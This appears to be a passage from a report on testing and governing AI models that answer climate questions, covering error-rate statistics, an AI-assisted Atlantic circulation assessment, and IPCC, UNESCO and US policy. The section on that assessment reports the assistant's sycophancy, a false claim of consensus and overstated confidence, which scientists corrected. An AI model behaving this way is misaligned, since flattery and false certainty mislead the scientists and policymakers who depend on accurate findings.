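Fixed standards may seem unfair, because people without an assistant also make mistakes. A small town with no coastal specialist, for example, might copy an old figure from a neighbour's plan. Suppose 20% of such figures are wrong, and the assistant is wrong 5% of the time. Of 1,000 towns, 200 would have a wrong figure without the assistant and 50 with it. Withholding the assistant until its error rate fell to 1% would leave 150 more towns with a wrong figure in the meantime.

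This is a good argument against demanding near-perfection before release. But a fair comparison must include all the town's options, such as using the assistant and paying an engineer to check the result. If the engineer catches four errors in five, the 50 wrong figures fall to 10. A few hours of checking cost little compared with a sea wall, so the assistant's advantage over an old plan doesn't justify skipping the check. The objection is much stronger for the pupil, who has no specialist to call.

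The comparison should also account for whether users make the same mistake. Towns that rely on different sources will make different mistakes, and a planner may notice that her figure disagrees with a neighboring town's. If 100 towns ask the same assistant, they may all get the same wrong figure, and their agreement will make it look correct.

Developers can make the comparison by giving similar users the same task with the assistant, with a web search and with their usual sources, then counting severe errors in the finished work. The assistant may not outperform the alternatives. When Remshard and colleagues made a similar comparison, their specialised chatbot did not clearly beat a web search at helping people rank climate actions.

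### How many questions a test needs

If an assistant makes a severe error in 1% of its answers, the chance that 300 independent answers contain none is 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 4.9%. The chance is even lower if the error rate is higher. So if testers ask 300 questions and find no severe error, they can say with 95% confidence that the rate is below about 1%.

The general calculation sets the chance of a clean result to 5%. If *p* is the error rate and *n* the number of questions,

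(1 – *p*)ⁿ = 0.05, which gives *p* ≈ 3/*n* when *n* is large.

| Questions without a severe error | Highest plausible error rate | Severe errors in a million answers at that rate |
|---|---|---|
| 30 | About 10% | 100,000 |
| 300 | About 1% | 10,000 |
| 3,000 | About 0.1% | 1,000 |
| 30,000 | About 0.01% | 100 |

The true rate of severe errors may be far below the limit, but the test is too small to show that. Even with a perfect score on CLINB's roughly 180 questions, an assistant could still make severe errors in up to about 1.7% of its answers, or 17,000 in a million.

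One severe error in 300 answers raises the highest plausible rate of such errors from 1% to about 1.6%. Testers would need more than 470 questions with only one severe error to bring it back to 1%.

A good system can also fail the test. A system with a true severe-error rate of 0.1% has a 26% chance of making at least one severe error in 300 answers. To have about a three-in-four chance of making none, a system needs a true rate roughly one-tenth of the limit being tested.

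If an expert needs 20 minutes to check an answer, checking 3,000 answers takes 1,000 hours. A company with millions of users can afford that, but a council can't. The council could instead ask the developer for its test results and pay experts to check only the few figures that the council's plan depends on.

### When a clean result misleads

The calculation assumes that the test questions are a random sample of the ones people will ask. Suppose 80% of real questions are about the global climate, where the assistant makes severe errors 0.1% of the time, and 20% are local, where it makes them 10% of the time. Its overall rate is then about 2.1%, or 21,000 severe errors per million answers. A test of 300 global questions would still have a 74% chance of finding no severe errors, and the developer would then announce a rate below 1%.

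Testers have to sample from real conversations, with users' consent, rather than just add more questions of the kind they already use. They also have to look separately at small groups of questions where an error would do the most harm. They should test the chatbot itself, since scores obtained through developer access do not reliably carry over to it.

Similar questions provide less information than their number suggests. If testers ask about ten harbours in each of 30 countries, and the assistant uses one national dataset for each country's ten, it will tend to get all ten right or all ten wrong. The test is then closer to 30 questions than to 300, and the limit is closer to 10%.

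The graders also have to recognise the errors. In Bulian and colleagues' 2023 trial, a majority of unaided raters caught deliberate flaws in only 60% of cases. If graders catch 60% of severe errors, finding none in 300 answers supports an upper limit of about 1.7% on the rate of such errors, rather than 1%.

A developer can also pass by testing enough versions. Each version with a true error rate of 1% has about a 5% chance of making no errors on a fresh set of 300 questions, so if a developer tests 20 such versions, there is a 63% chance that at least one will pass. Publishing only that result would be misleading. Outside testers should therefore keep their questions private and report every attempt.

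Finally, the limit applies only to the tested version. The IPCC's *Background material* (2026), a paper prepared for workshops that February, warns that companies update or withdraw models with little notice, so the same question may get a different answer later. A new search index or a change in the chatbot's hidden instructions could also change the answer, even if the model stays the same.

Rerunning a small set of questions after each update detects only large changes. If the severe error rate has risen to 10%, 50 questions will almost certainly reveal at least one severe error. If it has risen from 0.1% to 1%, the chance is only 39% with 50 questions, compared with 95% with 300. A public agency could ask its supplier to keep the tested version available until the next one has been tested.

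### What 13 scientists added to a draft

Tests estimate how often an assistant fails, but expert review is the main protection against its errors in a scientific assessment. The best-documented example is the late-2025 assessment of the Atlantic overturning circulation, a topic Buck and colleagues chose because it is difficult. Thirteen scientists worked with a Gemini-based assistant over five weeks. They had extensive experience leading reports for the IPCC and other institutions, but only a minority had published on the circulation.

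The assistant drafted an outline, which the scientists revised. It then expanded the outline into a full draft, using a collection of about 1,660 papers. Groups of scientists edited the sections, and four of them finished the combined text.

| | Assistant's draft | Final report |
|---|---|---|
| Words | 3,475 | 7,918 |
| Sentences | 131 | 288 |
| References | 26 | 67 |

The reference list had grown to 79 papers before the final edit. The group went through 104 versions in 46 hours and 33 minutes of logged time, or about three and a half hours per member. The introduction took half an hour, while the section on whether the circulation has varied and slowed took nearly a third of the total. That section went through 30 versions and grew from 7 references to 31.

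AI probably saved the scientists some time, but how much is very uncertain. The participants estimated that the job would have taken 100 to 200 hours without AI, which implies that they worked two to four times as fast with it. Yet four of the 13 said in a survey that they had worked more than ten times as fast, which would imply over 465 hours without it. These are guesses, and no second group did the job without AI. The log also left out any reading that people did outside the system. All 13 scientists were co-authors of the study, alongside staff of Google DeepMind, which develops Gemini.

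Buck and colleagues report that 93.9% of the draft's sentences survived, but this figure doesn't measure accuracy. They counted a sentence as surviving if the final report had one on the same theme, even if its meaning had changed. In one of their examples of a retained sentence, the draft recommended refining statistical early-warning signals, while the final version recommended moving beyond purely statistical signals to physical measurements, such as the transport of fresh water at the Atlantic's southern boundary.

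Of the 288 sentences in the final report, 168 had no counterpart in the draft. The scientists added recent conflicting findings, including measurements of heat exchange between the sea and the air that suggest the circulation has been more stable than previously thought. The draft had understated such conflicts. The scientists also corrected its false claim of consensus and its overstated confidence level, and replaced vague or emotive wording with more technical descriptions.

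Eight of the 13 noticed sycophancy, and none trusted the assistant fully. Four thought its first draft had limited their thinking, three disagreed and six were neutral. The group named traceable evidence, checks on numbers and unbiased selection of papers as the most important safeguards.

Human review is a weak safeguard unless the reviewer knows the field. A policy officer who got the same draft could tidy up its 131 sentences but would probably not know about the heat measurements.

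### What the IPCC allows

The IPCC has detailed rules on how authors may use AI for one forthcoming report, the Special Report on Climate Change and Cities. The IPCC workshop paper, which the organisation has not formally endorsed, describes the rules as they stood in early 2026. Authors may use AI for tasks such as searching the literature, organising data and translating, if they document and verify the results. They should not use it to write assessment text, draw scientific conclusions, create summaries or develop figures.

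A seven-page table sorts common tasks into permitted, permitted with caution and prohibited. Each chapter team must declare how it used AI, and support staff check all submitted material for AI use and plagiarism. Chapter teams on the cities report could not have worked as the Atlantic group did, because that group had the assistant write the first draft. The UN Environment Programme's similar rule for its latest *Global Environment Outlook* excluded AI-generated text and required prior approval and public disclosure of any other AI use.

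The workshop paper overstates AI's limits in defending a cautious approach. It lists things AI "cannot" do, such as judging a study's rigour or assigning confidence levels, and attributes these limits to how the systems work. For instance, it argues that a model trained on research from before 2020 can't meaningfully assess phenomena first observed in 2024 or 2025, but a user can give the model newer papers. Tests that particular models have failed also don't show that every later model will fail them.

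A better reason for the rule is that IPCC authors are responsible for their conclusions. They have to answer every review comment on their drafts and defend those conclusions before governments. An author who let a model choose "medium confidence" might be unable to explain the choice, even if it was correct.

The main argument for using more AI is the amount of research. By the workshop paper's estimate, the climate literature doubles every five to six years. Al Khourdajie (2025) reports in *The role of artificial intelligence in climate change scientific assessments*, an essay in *PLOS Climate*, that the IPCC cited about 60% of indexed climate studies in its first assessment but about 15% in AR6. Some of the fall may reflect a preference for better studies, but he warns that IPCC authors could overlook important findings.

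### Two roles for the IPCC

Al Khourdajie proposes two ways for the IPCC to use AI. In one, the IPCC would be a "producer" and run tools that researchers have already validated. For example, experts could label a sample of papers as relevant or irrelevant, software could learn from the labels and sort the rest, and the experts could check the results. Other tools could map which topics and regions the literature covers. The experts would still do the synthesis.

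In the first role, the IPCC controls the tool and has to prove that it works. As an "assessor", it would instead evaluate AI-assisted maps and reviews that other researchers have published, as it does with any scientific paper. This is closer to its existing job, but its authors need enough technical knowledge to spot a badly designed tool.

Which papers a literature search tool misses can matter more than how many. Suppose it finds 95% of 10,000 relevant studies. If the 500 it misses are a random mix, the conclusions may hardly change. If most are studies of African farming written in languages other than English, the assessment could lose a whole region's evidence, and its authors might not notice because they would see only the papers the tool found.

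Al Khourdajie also distinguishes limitations that engineers can reduce, such as errors that retrieval would prevent, from ones he considers inherent, such as the tendency to produce plausible falsehoods. He makes developers responsible for the first kind and wants users to learn to guard against the second. The division is not always clear. He treats the loss of IPCC confidence terms as inherent, yet developers could prevent much of it by following his advice to quote key findings word for word with their qualifiers. Developers should do this before they ask users to follow his other recommendation, to check every answer against the IPCC's reports.

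### An official IPCC chatbot

People already put IPCC reports through chatbots, so the IPCC has to decide whether to offer its own. *Potential futures for the IPCC’s approach to artificial intelligence* (2026), by Holly Jean Buck, Al Khourdajie and colleagues, discusses this choice. An official chatbot could reduce the number of conflicting interpretations. But two policymakers who asked it about thawing permafrost might still get slightly different summaries, which would weaken the IPCC's role as the source of a single agreed account.

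Developers can make a model's output more repeatable by reducing the randomness in how it selects tokens, but as Holly Jean Buck and colleagues point out, the model would then repeat any misreading consistently. A safer design would find the relevant passage and quote it verbatim, more like a search engine than a chatbot. Such a design would be less convenient and could still select a passage about the wrong scenario.

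The IPCC could also publish a curated set of its main statements, with their confidence terms, for other developers to use. This would help more people than an official chatbot would if few people visited it, but the IPCC could not control what the developers' models wrote around the statements.

A comprehensive AI policy for the IPCC would need the consensus of its member governments, which have yet to agree even on a timetable for the next reports. So for some time the IPCC may only be able to set rules for individual reports. The University of Reading, which hosted the February workshops, says they produced recommendations for the IPCC to consider. The leaders of the cities report plan to adopt what they can.

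A rule strict enough to ban AI help with language would mainly burden people whose first language is not English. In one survey that Holly Jean Buck and colleagues cite, they needed 91% more time to read papers and 51% more time to write them. The IPCC already has trouble representing research from outside the richest countries. The cities report's approach avoids much of this burden by allowing translation but not AI-written conclusions.

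### What UNESCO, COP31 and the US government ask for

Leona Verdadero, lead author of the November 2026 UNESCO study, advises people to treat AI models as one source among several, not their main one. She also told UN News, in an interview that Global Issues republished, that people should check facts and keep trusting climate scientists and other experts.

The advice to consult several sources is sensible, but it is hardest to follow for people who know least about the subject, many of whom turned to a chatbot to avoid doing that. The sources may also not be independent, since two chatbots may have learned from the same texts and a website may have copied its figure from a chatbot. A more useful rule for someone who intends to act on a figure would be to open the original report or dataset and check the place, date and scenario.

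On the day UNESCO presented the study at COP31, the conference's Turkish presidency and the UN's digital technology agency launched the *Antalya Artificial Intelligence Pledge*. The pledge is voluntary, creates no new obligations, and is open to governments, companies and other organisations. Anadolu Ajansı's *Antalya Yapay Zeka Taahhüdü'ne 80 destek beyanı, 271 somut taahhüt* (2026) reports that the pledge had drawn 80 declarations of support and 271 specific commitments by the launch.

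The pledge's stated aim is AI that is "sustainably powered, efficiently designed, transparently measured and available to all". That covers AI's environmental footprint and who can use it, but not whether its answers about the climate are right. Wider access could mean more people get wrong answers in languages that models handle poorly. A signatory with its own climate assistant could publish the assistant's rate of severe errors alongside its electricity use.

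In July 2025, the White House published *America's AI Action Plan*, which recommended removing references to climate change, misinformation, and diversity, equity and inclusion from the AI Risk Management Framework. The framework is a voluntary guide from a federal agency, the National Institute of Standards and Technology. The plan's stated reasons were to protect free speech and to ensure that AI systems the government buys reflect objective truth instead of "social engineering agendas".

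It is reasonable to worry that a government that decides what counts as misinformation could pressure developers to suppress legitimate disagreement, for example about the cost of climate policies. But much of what a climate assistant has to get right is factual. An agency can test, without favouring any climate policy, whether the assistant reports AR6's sea-level range for the correct scenario, and a government that wants truthful AI has good reason to run that test.
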